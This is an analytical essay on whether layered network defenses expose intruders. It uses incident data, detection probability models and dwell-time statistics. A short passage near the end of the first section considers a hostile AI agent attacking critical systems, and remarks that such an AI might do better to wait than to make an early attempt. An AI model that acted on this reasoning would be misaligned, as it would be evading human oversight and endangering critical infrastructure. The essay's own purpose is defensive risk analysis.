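# Do Layered Defenses Make Intruders Detectable? The Evidence from Cybersecurity and Its Bearing on AI Attackers

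## What is claimed, and the terms needed to test it

Layered defense, or defense in depth, means protecting a computer network with several measures arranged so that an intruder who gets past one still faces others. For example, a network might have a firewall at its edge, another between the office computers and the servers, a password and a second proof of identity required at each server, and monitoring software on the machines. The basic argument for this design is that every product has weaknesses and an attacker will eventually find one, so a network shouldn't rely on a single product.

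Many defenders go further and claim that layers also expose the intruder. They reason that someone who has to get through five barriers must do more than someone who has to get through one, that everything an intruder does leaves a record somewhere, and that these records can be used to detect them. In an undated strategy paper, *Defense in Depth*, the US National Security Agency advises that each mechanism between the adversary and the target should present its own obstacle and include detection as well as protection. The agency says this raises the adversary's risk of discovery and lowers the chance of success. Its example is a pair of nested firewalls, each coupled with intrusion detection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly says in *Network security fundamentals* (2025) that the right network design makes a compromise more difficult and malicious activity easier to detect.

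A network can have layered defenses and still be unable to detect intruders. Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth* collects official definitions of the term, and those from Oman, the Philippines and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mention layers, measures or barriers but not detection. *Characterizing Effects on the Cyber Adversary*, by Deborah Bodeau and Richard Graubart of the research organization MITRE, offers a vocabulary for stating "claims or hypotheses" about how defensive decisions affect an attacker's behavior. The claim that layers make intruders detectable is one such hypothesis.

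### Four links, each of which can fail

The claim depends on a chain of four statements:

1. Hardening forces the intruder to take extra actions. Hardening is anything that makes a system more difficult to enter or move through, such as patching, restricting access, dividing the network into segments, or monitoring it.
2. Those actions leave telemetry, the records that computers and networks keep of what happens on them.
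3. The telemetry becomes an alert, an automatic notice that something may be an attack.
4. Someone acts on the alert in time to matter.

Extra actions are only one possible result of hardening. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021) lists effects that a defense may have on an adversary, including "deter" (put the adversary off through fear or doubt), "delay" (make the attack take longer) and "exert" (raise the effort it requires). Faced with more effort, an adversary may give up, spend the extra resources and succeed anyway, or have to reveal methods held back for a more valuable target. If the intruder gives up, the defender benefits but has little to detect. NIST also warns readers not to assume that any of these effects, including detection, is complete. Hardening may also fail to add any steps, for example when an intruder has a stolen administrator's password.

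Defenders lack telemetry when they never collected it or didn't keep it. Jurgen Kutscher, who runs the consulting arm of the incident-response firm Mandiant, describes both problems in *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Routers and similar network devices typically lack the monitoring software that ordinary computers carry, and intruders using one backdoor on such devices have stayed for nearly 400 days. By then, an organization that follows the standard practice of deleting logs after 90 days will have no record of how they got in.

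A person usually has to judge an alert before anyone responds to it. In *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), the security practitioner Richard Bejtlich distinguished indicators from warnings. An indicator should start an analysis, and an analyst then has to check it against network traffic, system logs and other evidence before it becomes a warning that someone can escalate. Bejtlich added that analysts who learn of a new indicator can search stored records for it, which catches intruders whom the first pass missed, though possibly long after the theft.

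How quickly defenders must respond depends on the intruder. Often one criminal group breaks in and another does the damage. According to Kutscher, the median time between the break-in and the hand-over to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The damage comes after the hand-over, but a security team can no longer count on those hours to deal with a routine-looking alert. Organizations can test whether their defenders would notice and respond in time by hiring a red team, a group of authorized testers who imitate an attacker.

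### An ordinary intrusion, seen from the defender's side

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by three Lockheed Martin employees (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), gives the best-known description of an intrusion as a series of stages. It borrows the term "kill chain" from military targeting and lists seven stages: studying the target, preparing a malicious file, delivering it, triggering it, installing a lasting foothold, opening a channel back to the intruder's server, and doing what the intruder came to do. For most purposes four are enough: first access, higher privileges, lateral movement, and theft or damage. In remarks published by the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing, Curt Dukes, a senior National Security Agency official, described a similar sequence in the break-ins his agency had helped to clean up. The intruders got a foothold on poorly patched systems, raised their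 privileges and then took personal data.

A break-in at a large US federal agency in July 2024 illustrates the stages. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency investigated it and published the timeline in *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from an Incident Response Engagement* (2025).

**First access.** The intruders scanned an internet-facing map server for weaknesses and broke in on July 11 through a flaw that had been public for 11 days. Scans, failed logins and unusual connections are examples of noise, meaning intruder activity that a defender could notice. Investigators later found the scan in the web logs, coming from the same internet address as the break-in. But internet-facing servers receive a great many scans, and at this stage a defender may have little to distinguish the one that matters. When intruders try to get in through an e-mail attachment, a person may detect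 the attack. Hutchins and colleagues list the "vigilant user" as the means of detection at delivery.

An intruder usually arrives with the limited rights of whatever program or account they broke into, and needs **higher privileges**. Typical signs of this step are repeated failed logins, newly created accounts and known attack tools on a disk. In the federal case, the intruders relied mainly on guessing passwords by brute force, tried a publicly available tool against an old flaw, and created accounts that someone later deleted. They did obtain higher privileges, but CISA could not establish how, even though investigators examined the machines afterward.

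Endpoint detection and response (EDR) begins to matter at this stage. EDR is software on individual computers that records behavior and flags or blocks what looks suspicious. On July 15, four days after the break-in, the agency's EDR detected one of the intruders' tools on the map server and raised an alert, but nobody at the agency saw it.

**Lateral movement** is an intruder's spread from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. Virus Bulletin's *NCSC gives important advice on lateral movement* (2018) compares the inside of many networks to an open-plan office, where someone who has got through the front door can often reach the valuable targets with little trouble. Two defenses are meant to limit this spread. Segmentation divides a network into smaller ones and controls the traffic between them, and least privilege gives users and systems only the access their work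 requires. CERT NZ, New Zealand's computer emergency team, describes lateral movement as happening in tandem with privilege escalation, in which the intruder gains greater access rights.

A defender might see scans coming from inside the network, or connections between machines that don't normally communicate. These signs become harder to spot as the intruder gains privileges. According to CrowdStrike's *What is Lateral Movement?*, an intruder with administrator privileges can move through the network in ways that look like normal traffic. (CrowdStrike sells EDR software and has an interest in making the problem sound difficult, but the point is widely accepted.) Intruders can blend in further by living off the land, which means using the victim's own legitimate tools and accounts instead of malware. The intruders at the federal agency did some of this, but they were not especially quiet.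 They scanned the internal network extensively from July 15 to July 31, broke into a second map server on July 24 through the same unpatched flaw, and moved from the first map server to a web server, which had no endpoint protection, and then to a database server.

**Theft or damage.** The signs at this stage are large outgoing transfers, odd database queries and files that suddenly become unreadable, and they come late. Defenders can improve their chances with decoys, which are fake machines, files or credentials with no legitimate use, so any contact with one signals an intruder. In a factory or power station, the first reaction may come from a safety instrumented system, an independent controller that shuts the process down when readings become dangerous, whatever the cause.

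The intruders seem not to have reached this stage at the federal agency, as CISA lists no theft or damage among their activities. On July 31 the EDR software flagged a file on the database server as suspected malware. More alerts followed, and this time the security team responded. By August 1 the team had used the EDR software to contain the intrusion.

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's first access and the discovery of the intrusion. Security firms usually publish it as a median, which Reed (2023), writing for IBM, defines as the median number of days an attacker is present before detection. The dwell time here was about three weeks. It would have been four days if someone had read the July 15 alert, with no change to the network, the intruders or the software.

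The missed alert also illustrates the whole claim fairly well. The agency restricted access to its internal network from outside. The intruders got around the restriction by installing a tool that relayed their traffic through a machine they already controlled, and the EDR detected this tool. The extra step they took to get past a layer therefore left a trace that triggered an alert, but nobody read the alert for more than two weeks. The example is limited evidence, since the tool also served as the intruders' channel to their own server and they might have installed something like it on an open network. But it suggests that the number of layers does not predict how soon an intruder is found.

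### Two dilemmas

Security people have long talked about the "defender's dilemma", in which the defender must close every gap but the attacker needs only one. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recently restated it for attacks in the age of AI, referring to working paths to the attacker's objective instead of gaps.

Bejtlich thought this was incomplete. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), he also described an "intruder's dilemma", in which the defender needs to detect only one indicator of the intruder's presence to start responding. He argued that this applies even on a single machine, and that discovery becomes more likely as the intruder spreads to more machines.

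Others have since taken up the idea. Zeltser, a security writer, credits David Bianco with expanding it in 2023 under the name "attacker's dilemma", although slides from Splunk (2022), a maker of log-analysis software, already use the phrase. In *Five Lies and a Truth*, Bianco calls the defender's dilemma actively harmful, arguing that it leads to bad decisions and demoralizes defenders, though it could have these effects and still be true.

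The two dilemmas are compatible because they describe different parts of an attack. The defender's dilemma is about the many ways into a network, while the intruder's dilemma is about the steps that remain after entry. The number of remaining steps depends on how the defender has built the network. If the network has few internal barriers, there may be very few steps, and the intruder's dilemma hardly matters. The best argument for expecting layers to help with detection is that they lengthen the part of the attack in which the intruder, rather than the defender, must avoid mistakes.

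However, "only needs one" leaves out how good each opportunity is, and we can calculate how much that matters. Bejtlich himself qualified the claim. He wrote that detection depends on visibility, which is often outside the security team's control because other departments own the computers. He offered the intruder's dilemma partly as an argument for getting that visibility.

Hutchins and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a single mitigation anywhere breaks the chain and that these intruders therefore have no inherent advantage. But a mitigation can stop an intruder without anyone noticing, and that intruder can come back. Their argument relies on intruders coming back, because intruders reuse tools and infrastructure to keep costs down, and defenders who have studied one attempt can recognize the next. In their illustration of three attempts by the same adversary, the second uses new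 packaging and a new delivery route and gets past the detections at both stages, but it fails because the defenders had learned about its exploit from the first. An intruder who came only once, with fresh tools at every stage, would give the defenders much less to recognize.

### The rival hypothesis

Hardening could also select for quieter intruders. Clumsy attackers would fail or go elsewhere, and those who still got in would know how to avoid notice. They may also adapt by avoiding machines that have sensors. In 2011, Hutchins and colleagues observed that widespread patching and hardening had removed the easiest openings, but the most capable groups still got in with custom tools that patching and anti-virus software could not stop.

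Some current evidence supports this. Kutscher reports that the global median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, and thinks the rise "likely" reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defenses. Espionage groups in particular chose routers and other devices that do not normally run EDR. But a different mix of cases could also explain a three-day change in the median. Avoiding sensors is also a response to monitoring, which is only one kind of hardening, so this evidence does not show how intruders respond to better patching or more segments.

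Both hypotheses could be true of the same network. Extra layers might reduce the number of intruders, catch most of those who remain, and leave a few who are harder to find than any earlier intruder. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm those few can do.

The question matters for AI because some people worry that a capable AI agent might turn hostile and attack critical systems. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to plan and carry out many steps with little or no human direction. Some hope that hardened targets would force such an agent into an early, visible attempt before it was strong enough to succeed, giving people both warning and time to respond. That would happen only if all four links hold against an attacker that may be more capable than the human intruders on whom most of the evidence is based, and only if the AI makes an attempt at all, when it might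 do better to wait.

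## How layers add up to a chance of detection

According to the intruder's dilemma, defenders have to detect only one of an intruder's steps. How much this helps depends on how likely they are to detect each step and whether an intruder who evades one detector will probably evade the next.

### The compound formula

Suppose an intruder has to complete n steps, and the defenders have a chance p₁ of detecting the first, p₂ of detecting the second, and so on. To stay hidden, the intruder has to get away with all of them. If the steps are independent, so that a miss at one step makes a miss at the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of this is the product of the separate chances of a miss. The chance that the defenders detect at least one step is then:

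1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), or 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) for short

If an intruder must take six steps and has a 20% chance of being detected at each, the chance of going undetected is 0.8⁶ = 26%, so defenders detect 74% of intruders. Detectors that each miss four times out of five can therefore catch most intruders when combined, which is the main mathematical reason for expecting layers to expose people. But the result depends heavily on the chance of detection at each step. At 5% per step, defenders detect only about a quarter of intruders over six steps, and they would need 26 steps to detect 74%.

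Each p also depends on three of the four links in the chain. If 80% of steps leave telemetry, half of that telemetry produces an alert, and someone acts on half of those alerts in time, then p is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. If an organization reads none of its alerts, p is zero at every step, and adding layers doesn't raise its chance of detecting an intruder.

The formula doesn't account for when detection happens. In the example, the defenders detect only 49% of intruders within the first three steps. If the theft happens at step four, detections at steps five and six still count toward the 74% but come too late to prevent it.

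It also assumes that the number of steps is fixed, although intruders choose their own route. *Measuring and Improving the Effectiveness of Defense-in-Depth Postures* (Mell, Shook and Harang, 2016) measures the depth of a defense by a kind of shortest path through an attack graph, a map of the routes open to an attacker. On this view, n should be the number of steps on the shortest route, which may be small even in a network with many security products.

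### Blind spots common to all layers

Suppose that 40% of intruders use a method that none of the six layers can detect, such as logging in with a stolen password that every layer accepts as valid. The formula still applies to the other 60%, so overall detection falls to 0.6 × 74%, or 44%. Doubling the layers to twelve raises it only to 56%, and no number of layers can raise it above 60%.

Part of this drop comes from the lower average chance of detection per step, which is now 12% instead of 20%. Six independent steps at 12% would detect 54% of intruders. The rest of the drop, from 54% to 44%, happens because the steps are not independent, and an intruder missed at one step is more likely to be missed at the others.

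Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general rule for two detectors, A and B, which miss a share Q(A) and Q(B) of attacks on average:

chance that both miss = Q(A) × Q(B) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two detectors tend to miss the same attacks. It is zero if their misses are independent, positive if they share weaknesses, and negative if each is good at catching what the other misses. A designer should want a negative covariance.

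In the blind-spot example, the covariance between any two layers is tiny. Each layer misses 88% of intruders on average, so multiplying their miss rates gives a 77.4% chance that two layers both miss, close to the true figure of 78.4%. Over six layers, the same method gives a 46% chance that an intruder escapes, but the true figure is 56%. Someone who tested the layers only in pairs could easily conclude that the shared blind spot didn't matter.

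Littlewood and Strigini took this mathematics from software reliability. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program, in the hope that the versions won't all fail at once. If two versions each fail once in a thousand uses and fail independently, both will fail at once in one use in a million. Littlewood and Strigini write that such claims of independence are "rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments, separately written versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, though the combined systems were still a lot more reliable than single versions.

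In Littlewood and Strigini's security example, each additional server adds about the same amount of work for an attacker who has to guess a different password for each one, but almost none for an attacker who uses a hidden back door in software that all the servers run. Whether the servers count as layers therefore depends on the attack, so they recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack and then adding up the results. The 44% above is such a sum, for two types of intruder. They also recommend choosing each layer to be strong against whatever is most likely to get through the others.

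#### How much real products overlap

In *Correlation Of Detection Failures* (2013), Stefan Frei of the product-testing company NSS Labs compared 37 firewalls, intrusion-prevention devices and endpoint products on up to 1,711 known exploits. He worked out how many exploits both products would miss in each of 606 pairs. Only 3% of the pairs stopped every exploit. For 91% of the pairs, multiplying the two products' miss rates underestimated their joint misses, on average by a factor of 6.1. In a 2013 test of nine firewalls, no exploit would have been expected to get past more than three if their failures were independent, but eight exploits got past all nine. Frei attributes the shared failures to most vendors relying on the same sources of threat intelligence and so having the same gaps.

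Adding a second product was still worthwhile. A single network device missed 5.8% of exploits on average and a pair missed 0.8%, a sevenfold improvement. If the devices' misses had been independent, the improvement would have been roughly seventeenfold.

Boggs, Du and Stolfo at Columbia University found much less overlap in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*. They took malicious links from a live feed of spam e-mail, used them to infect vulnerable machines, and matched each infection to its e-mail, web addresses, network traffic and files. This let them test more than 40 products on the same attacks, even though some read e-mail and others scanned files. They grouped the attacks into 36 clusters, and counted a cluster as detected only if the product raised an alert on every attack in it. On average, the products overlapped only slightly more than independent ones would, and some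 pairs overlapped less.

For example, the best antivirus product caught 29 of the 36 clusters and the best system for rating web domains caught 22. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss 2.7 clusters on average. They actually missed three, all of which a spam filter caught.

These results are compatible because two products together can't miss more attacks than the better one misses alone. If both products are poor, their joint misses can't be many times what independence predicts. The endpoint products in Frei's tests missed 45% of exploits each, and their joint misses were only 1.3 times the prediction. The large factors came from network devices that missed few exploits. The products in the Columbia study caught only 11.3 of the 36 clusters on average at first scan, so their joint misses couldn't have been six times the prediction even if the products were all identical.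 This suggests that ignoring overlap is most misleading for networks with good products, where the predicted chance of a joint miss is very small.

The type of data each product inspects probably matters as well. Frei's network devices all inspected network traffic, while the three products that together covered the Columbia attacks looked at files, domains and e-mails. Even products of one type can add something, though. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues ran 1,599 malware samples through 32 antivirus engines and found significant gains from using more than one (*Diversity for Security*). A buyer can't tell from separate test scores which additional product will help. *ALDR* (2011) notes that a product that tests well alone may be "completely redundant" beside those an organization already has. Asad and Gashi (2021) likewise say the important question is which set of defenses improves security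 more, and by how much, rather than whether defense in depth is a good idea.

None of these tests involved an opponent looking for the overlap. Frei used published exploits, and Boggs and colleagues used mass spam, which they describe as the least sophisticated class of attacker they considered. They expected data on the most capable attackers to be nearly impossible to collect. A capable intruder could look for a blind spot and use it every time, and then the relevant share would be closer to 100% than to 40%. Stolfo, Bellovin and Evans warn in *Measuring Security* that in computer security "any assumptions embedded in a metric are potential vulnerabilities". Independence is such an assumption, because an attacker can make it false.

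### The failed-attempt model

Hardening adds steps, which the compound formula accounts for, but it also makes individual steps more difficult, which the formula leaves out. Harder steps make intruders fail more often, and failures are often easier to notice than successes. A wrong password, for example, produces an error in a log instead of an ordinary login.

In a simple model, each try at a layer succeeds with chance q. If it fails, the defenders notice with chance d. If they don't notice, the intruder tries again. In this first version, the defenders never notice a success.

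Let U be the chance of getting through one layer unnoticed. The intruder can succeed at once, with chance q. Otherwise the intruder can fail without the defenders noticing, with chance (1 − q)(1 − d), and is then back at the start with the same chance U as before. So:

U = q + (1 − q)(1 − d)U

Solving for U gives:

U = q / (q + d(1 − q))

An intruder makes (1 − q)/q failed tries on average before a success. Multiplying this number by d gives the exact odds of detection at a layer. If q and d are both 0.1, the intruder fails nine times on average and the odds of detection are 0.9 to 1, a probability of 47%.

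The table shows what happens over five layers when d = 0.1.

| Chance that a try succeeds (q) | Average number of failures | Intruder passes all five layers unnoticed | The same, if defenders notice successes as often as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 95% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 62% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 45 | 4% | 2% |

The number of layers and the quality of the monitoring are the same in every row, yet the share of intruders who pass unnoticed ranges from 4% to 95%. In this model, layers expose intruders by making them fail, so layers that rarely cause a failure expose few intruders. It would take about 290 layers with q = 0.9 to match five layers with q = 0.1. Better monitoring doesn't fully make up for easy layers. Even if the defenders noticed every failure, 59% of intruders with q = 0.9 would get through five layers unnoticed because they would never fail.

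The value of q depends on both the intruder and the layer. A login page might have a q of 0.1 or less for someone guessing passwords and close to 1 for someone who has bought the right password. A hardened network can therefore be very good at exposing ordinary criminals but nearly useless for exposing a well-prepared one.

The least realistic assumption is that defenders never notice a successful attempt. At the federal agency in 2024, the July 15 alert was about a tool that the intruders had successfully installed, which this model would have treated as undetectable. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), which has the closest published model, treats every attempt as a chance for detection, whether or not it succeeds. The last column of the table uses that assumption. Each layer ends with exactly one success, so the intruder's chance of passing it undetected falls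 by a further 10%, and over five layers by 41%. This makes little difference for the clumsy intruder, whose failures were already enough for defenders to detect. But the share of skilled intruders detected rises from 5% to 44%. For defenders worried about skilled attackers, most of the benefit comes from monitoring successful actions, such as the creation of a new administrator account or an unusual connection between two servers.

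Assuming a fixed d also favors the defenders. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (2019) models an attack as a series of moves, each of which may leak information about the attacker, and notes that a skillful attacker can reduce the chance of a leak at every move. Attackers with a high q are therefore likely to have a low d as well, and both make them harder to detect.

The model also treats repeated tries as independent, with fixed odds. In practice, an attack on a patched flaw will fail every time, and an intruder may learn from one failure how to avoid the next, or may give up.

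*Lessons Learned from the deployment of a high-interaction honeypot* (2007) describes a decoy computer on the internet that recorded 248,717 attempts to connect through its remote-login service. Only 344 succeeded, which is more than 700 failures for every success. These figures are old and combine many different attackers, most of them probably automated scripts, so they don't give a q for any one intruder. They do show that failures can be too common to rely on for detection, since the decoy received about 1,900 attempts a day and nobody can investigate each failed login on a machine like that. For this reason, d may be very low at the edge of a network. But a single failed login to a database from a machine that has never contacted it before could be well worth investigating.

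### The base-rate problem

Even when monitoring software works well, most of its alerts can be false. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) shows why, beginning with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick. People tend to overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

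Intrusions are also rare compared with ordinary activity. A network might have a million events a day, ten of them malicious. Software that catches 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones would produce nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so fewer than 1% of alerts would be real. Catching all ten malicious events would barely change this. To make half the alerts real, the software would have to cut its false alarms to nine a day, or about one per 111,000 innocent events.

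Axelsson's own example is a small site with a couple of dozen users. It produces 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If the system detected every intrusion and raised one false alarm per 100,000 events, two-thirds of its alerts would be real, but at one false alarm per 1,000 events, only about 2% would be. He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most people have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

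Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his target, though the best, which looked for known attacks, came close to it. Those products are no longer in use, but the arithmetic still applies. He expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions.

This complicates the case for layers because each new detector adds false alarms, as Littlewood and Strigini also point out. Suppose the network above adds a second, equally good detector that checks the same events, and staff receive an alert whenever either one fires. If the detectors are independent, they catch 99% of malicious events instead of 90%. But false alarms double to about 2,000 a day, and the share of real alerts falls to 0.5%. The compound formula counts only the gain in detection, but if the extra alerts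 make analysts less careful, every p in the formula goes down.

The organization could instead alert staff only when both detectors fire. It would then catch 81% of malicious events and have about one false alarm a day, so nearly 90% of its alerts would be real. This assumes that the detectors' false alarms are also independent, but an administrator's emergency repair at 3 a.m., for example, could easily set off both. Still, layers could help in a way that the compound formula leaves out. An intruder who has to go through several steps leaves a sequence of events, and the whole sequence may be much rarer in innocent activity than any one event in it. *PARD-SSM* (2026) applies this idea by proposing a detector that estimates from the sequence of network data which stage an attack has reached. According to the paper, each phase of an attack may look like legitimate use on its own, so a detector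 that judges each connection separately will either raise the alarm late or flood staff with false positives.

Axelsson acknowledged that his probabilities were educated guesses, that he treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect, and that he had to decide how many log records count as one event. The last of these limits matters a lot for the intruder's dilemma. Suppose all ten malicious events in the million belong to a single intruder, and analysts have time to examine 100 of the day's 1,009 alerts, picked at random. They have a 61% chance of picking at least one of the nine real alerts, even though fewer than 1% of alerts are real. They would still have to recognize it as real after looking at dozens of false ones.

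*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) re-examines Axelsson's argument and calls for researchers to analyze false alarms as closely as correct detections. A detector with very few false alarms can be useful even if it misses most of what intruders do. If only one of the ten malicious events touches a decoy, and an employee accidentally touches it once a day, half of its alerts are real.

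## What dwell-time statistics show

The median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations fell from 416 days in 2011 to 14 in 2025. The drop alone doesn't show that intruders have become easier to detect, because a median dwell time depends on who attacks, who hires the investigators and whether the attackers announce themselves, as well as on how good defenders are at detection.

### The figures for 2025

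Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that the firm spent more than 500,000 hours investigating in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. These workers hardly test a network's layered defenses, because the company that hires them gives them an account.

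Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders alerted them in another 34%, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14%. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), the median dwell time was about nine days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when they learned of it from outside.

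Help Net Security also gives an outside figure of 11 days for 2024, but the increase to 25 days in 2025 may reflect a difference in definitions. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives a 2024 median of 26 days when an outside organization notified the victim and five when the attacker did. The figure of 11 probably combines the two. If the figure of 25 covers only outside organizations, their notifications took about as long in 2025 as in 2024.

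Sophos, which sells security software and monitoring, reports much shorter times. Its *Nowhere, man* (2026) analyzes 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025 and finds a median dwell time of three days. The intruders took a median of 3.4 hours to go after the victim's Active Directory server, which holds the network's accounts and permissions.

| Cases | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| Sophos, clients it already monitored | 2 days |
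| Sophos, all cases | 3 days |
| Sophos, victims who called for help | 5 days |
| Sophos, victims who called for help, without ransomware | 6 days |
| Mandiant, all cases | 14 days |
| Mandiant, espionage | 122 days |

The table suggests why the two firms' medians differ. Sophos was already watching the networks in 69% of its cases. Leaving those cases out raises its median from three days to five, and leaving out ransomware as well raises it to six. The remaining gap between Sophos' six days and Mandiant's 14 is probably due to differences in the victims and their attackers. Organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees made up 84% of Sophos' cases, and they are less likely to attract spies. The most common victims in Mandiant's cases were technology and financial companies.

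Almost all of the intruders in both datasets were human. Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and Sophos' responders verified only one case of an attacker using generative AI, a fake video that the target promptly reported.

### The long fall

The table below gives Mandiant's median dwell time for each year. The figures up to 2017 come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* (2018), those for 2018 to 2021 from SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact*, and the 2022 figure from ITWeb's *Global median dwell time declines to just over two weeks* (2023).

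| Year | Days | Year | Days | Year | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 2016 | 99 | 2021 | 21 |
| 2012 | 243 | 2017 | 101 | 2022 | 16 |
| 2013 | 229 | 2018 | 78 | 2023 | 10 |
| 2014 | 205 | 2019 | 56 | 2024 | 11 |
| 2015 | 146 | 2020 | 24 | 2025 | 14 |

Mandiant has presented the fall in dwell time as progress. Steven Stone, then a vice president there, spoke of "really robust improvement" in IT Brew's *A low dwell time reflects a high speed security landscape* (2022). SecurityWeek suggested that the same figures may have had less to do with better defenses than with the rise of ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to restore them.

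### Ransomware that announces itself

A ransomware gang has to reveal itself to get paid, which ends its dwell time. SecurityWeek reported that the median dwell time for ransomware in 2021 was four days in the Americas, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and nine days in Asia and the Pacific. It also noted that Mandiant counted extortion notes as outside notifications, so ransom demands could make it look as if outsiders were giving warning faster.

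Suppose ransomware always comes to light after four days, while defenders take anywhere from 0 to 100 days to find other intruders, with every length equally common. The median for the other intruders is 50 days. If 20 of 100 cases involve ransomware, the overall median is 37.5 days, when those 20 cases and 30 of the 80 others have come to light. If 40 involve ransomware, the median falls to about 17 days, when those 40 and only 10 of the 60 others have come to light.

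| Ransomware's share of cases | Median for ransomware | Median for other intrusions | Median for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 50 days | 50 days |
| 20% | 4 days | 50 days | 37.5 days |
| 40% | 4 days | 50 days | 16.7 days |
| 50% | 4 days | 50 days | 4 days |

Defenders in this example never get any better at finding anyone, yet the median falls by more than 90%.

Ransomware probably can't explain the whole fall in Mandiant's figures, however. It made up only 13% of the firm's cases in 2025, according to Help Net Security. Attackers announced themselves in 44% of those, or about 6% of all cases. They announced themselves in 14% of all cases, so the remaining 8% must have involved something else, such as a threat to publish stolen data. Ransomware and other self-announced attacks therefore made up about 21% of cases.

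Suppose we drop all of these cases and assume that each lasted less than 14 days. The median of the remaining cases would be at about the 61st percentile of the original ones. It would match the 2017 median of 101 days only if dwell times rose from 14 days at the 50th percentile to 101 at the 61st, which seems unlikely. The 2021 figures also fit the ransomware explanation badly. SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant saw slightly less ransomware that year, but the median still fell from 24 days to 21.

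The median for intrusions that victims found themselves may be more useful, since it leaves out cases revealed by ransom notes. Globally, it was 57.5 days in 2017, 12 in 2020, 18 in 2021, 10 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. This is the best evidence in the series that detection has improved, but most of the improvement came before 2021. In 2021 this median rose by half while the headline figure fell. The headline figure fell again in 2022, to 16 days, even though ITWeb reports that more victims were learning of intrusions from outsiders.

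### A changing mix of attackers and clients

Mandiant attributes the rise in median dwell time to 14 days largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers, so the rise doesn't show that defenders got worse. Espionage groups made up 8% of the groups and clusters of activity that Mandiant observed in 2024 and 16% in 2025, while financially motivated ones fell from 55% to 41%.

The same reasoning applies to the years when the median was falling. The 2025 median for espionage cases, 122 days, is longer than the median for all of Mandiant's cases in 2016 or 2017. If spies made up most of the firm's early work, defenders may have gained little against them since then, and the median may have fallen largely because criminals in more of a hurry arrived. Checking this would require a separate series of medians for espionage cases.

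A single campaign can also affect the figures. SecurityWeek reports that 17% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated for its 2022 report came through compromised suppliers, and that 86% of those were related to one supplier, SolarWinds. About one in seven of all the intrusions was therefore related to SolarWinds. When investigators expose such a campaign, many victims learn of it at once, and each adds a dwell time to the data even though most detected nothing.

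Investigators also see only the cases that clients bring them. A company that catches an intruder within an hour and cleans up by itself has no reason to call Mandiant. If more companies learned to do this, the short cases would drop out of Mandiant's data and the median dwell time could rise. The services an investigator offers can also change the mix of cases. Sophos recorded four times as many attempts to take over business e-mail accounts as the year before, which it suspects was due to a new service that lets clients hire its investigators by the hour.

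### Faster attackers

Attackers who finish sooner can shorten dwell times even if defenders don't improve. Suppose defenders would take between 0 and 20 days to find an intruder, with each length of time equally likely, and intruders issue a ransom demand on day ten. The defenders find half of the intruders before the demand, after a median of five days. If the intruders issue the demand on day four instead, the defenders find only 20% of them first, after a median of two days. Even the median dwell time for intrusions that victims found themselves therefore falls, although the defenders are no faster and catch fewer intruders before the demand.

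Between 2024 and 2025, the share of intrusions that victims found themselves rose from 43% to 52%, while the median time they took to find them fell from ten days to nine. Faster attackers alone would have lowered both figures, so this looks more like better detection, though a change in Mandiant's mix of clients could produce the same pattern.

There is plenty of evidence that attackers have become faster. CrowdStrike publishes an average "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that this average fell from 1 hour 58 minutes in the company's 2018 report to 48 minutes in 2025 and 29 minutes in 2026 (the last figure is for criminals only). CrowdStrike used to advise defenders to detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within ten and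 fix the problem within 60. Adam Meyers, who runs the company's operations against attackers, now calls that rule "kind of dead". Sophos' three-day median dwell time is roughly 150 times as long as the latest breakout time.

The median time for one criminal group to hand over access to another has fallen even more, to 22 seconds. Groups that break in used to sell access on underground markets, but now they often work directly with a second group and install its malware or network tunnels during the first infection. Mandiant saw hand-overs in 9% of its 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. Kutscher reports that they matter most for ransomware, where intruders got in through an earlier compromise in 30% of cases, twice the share in 2024.

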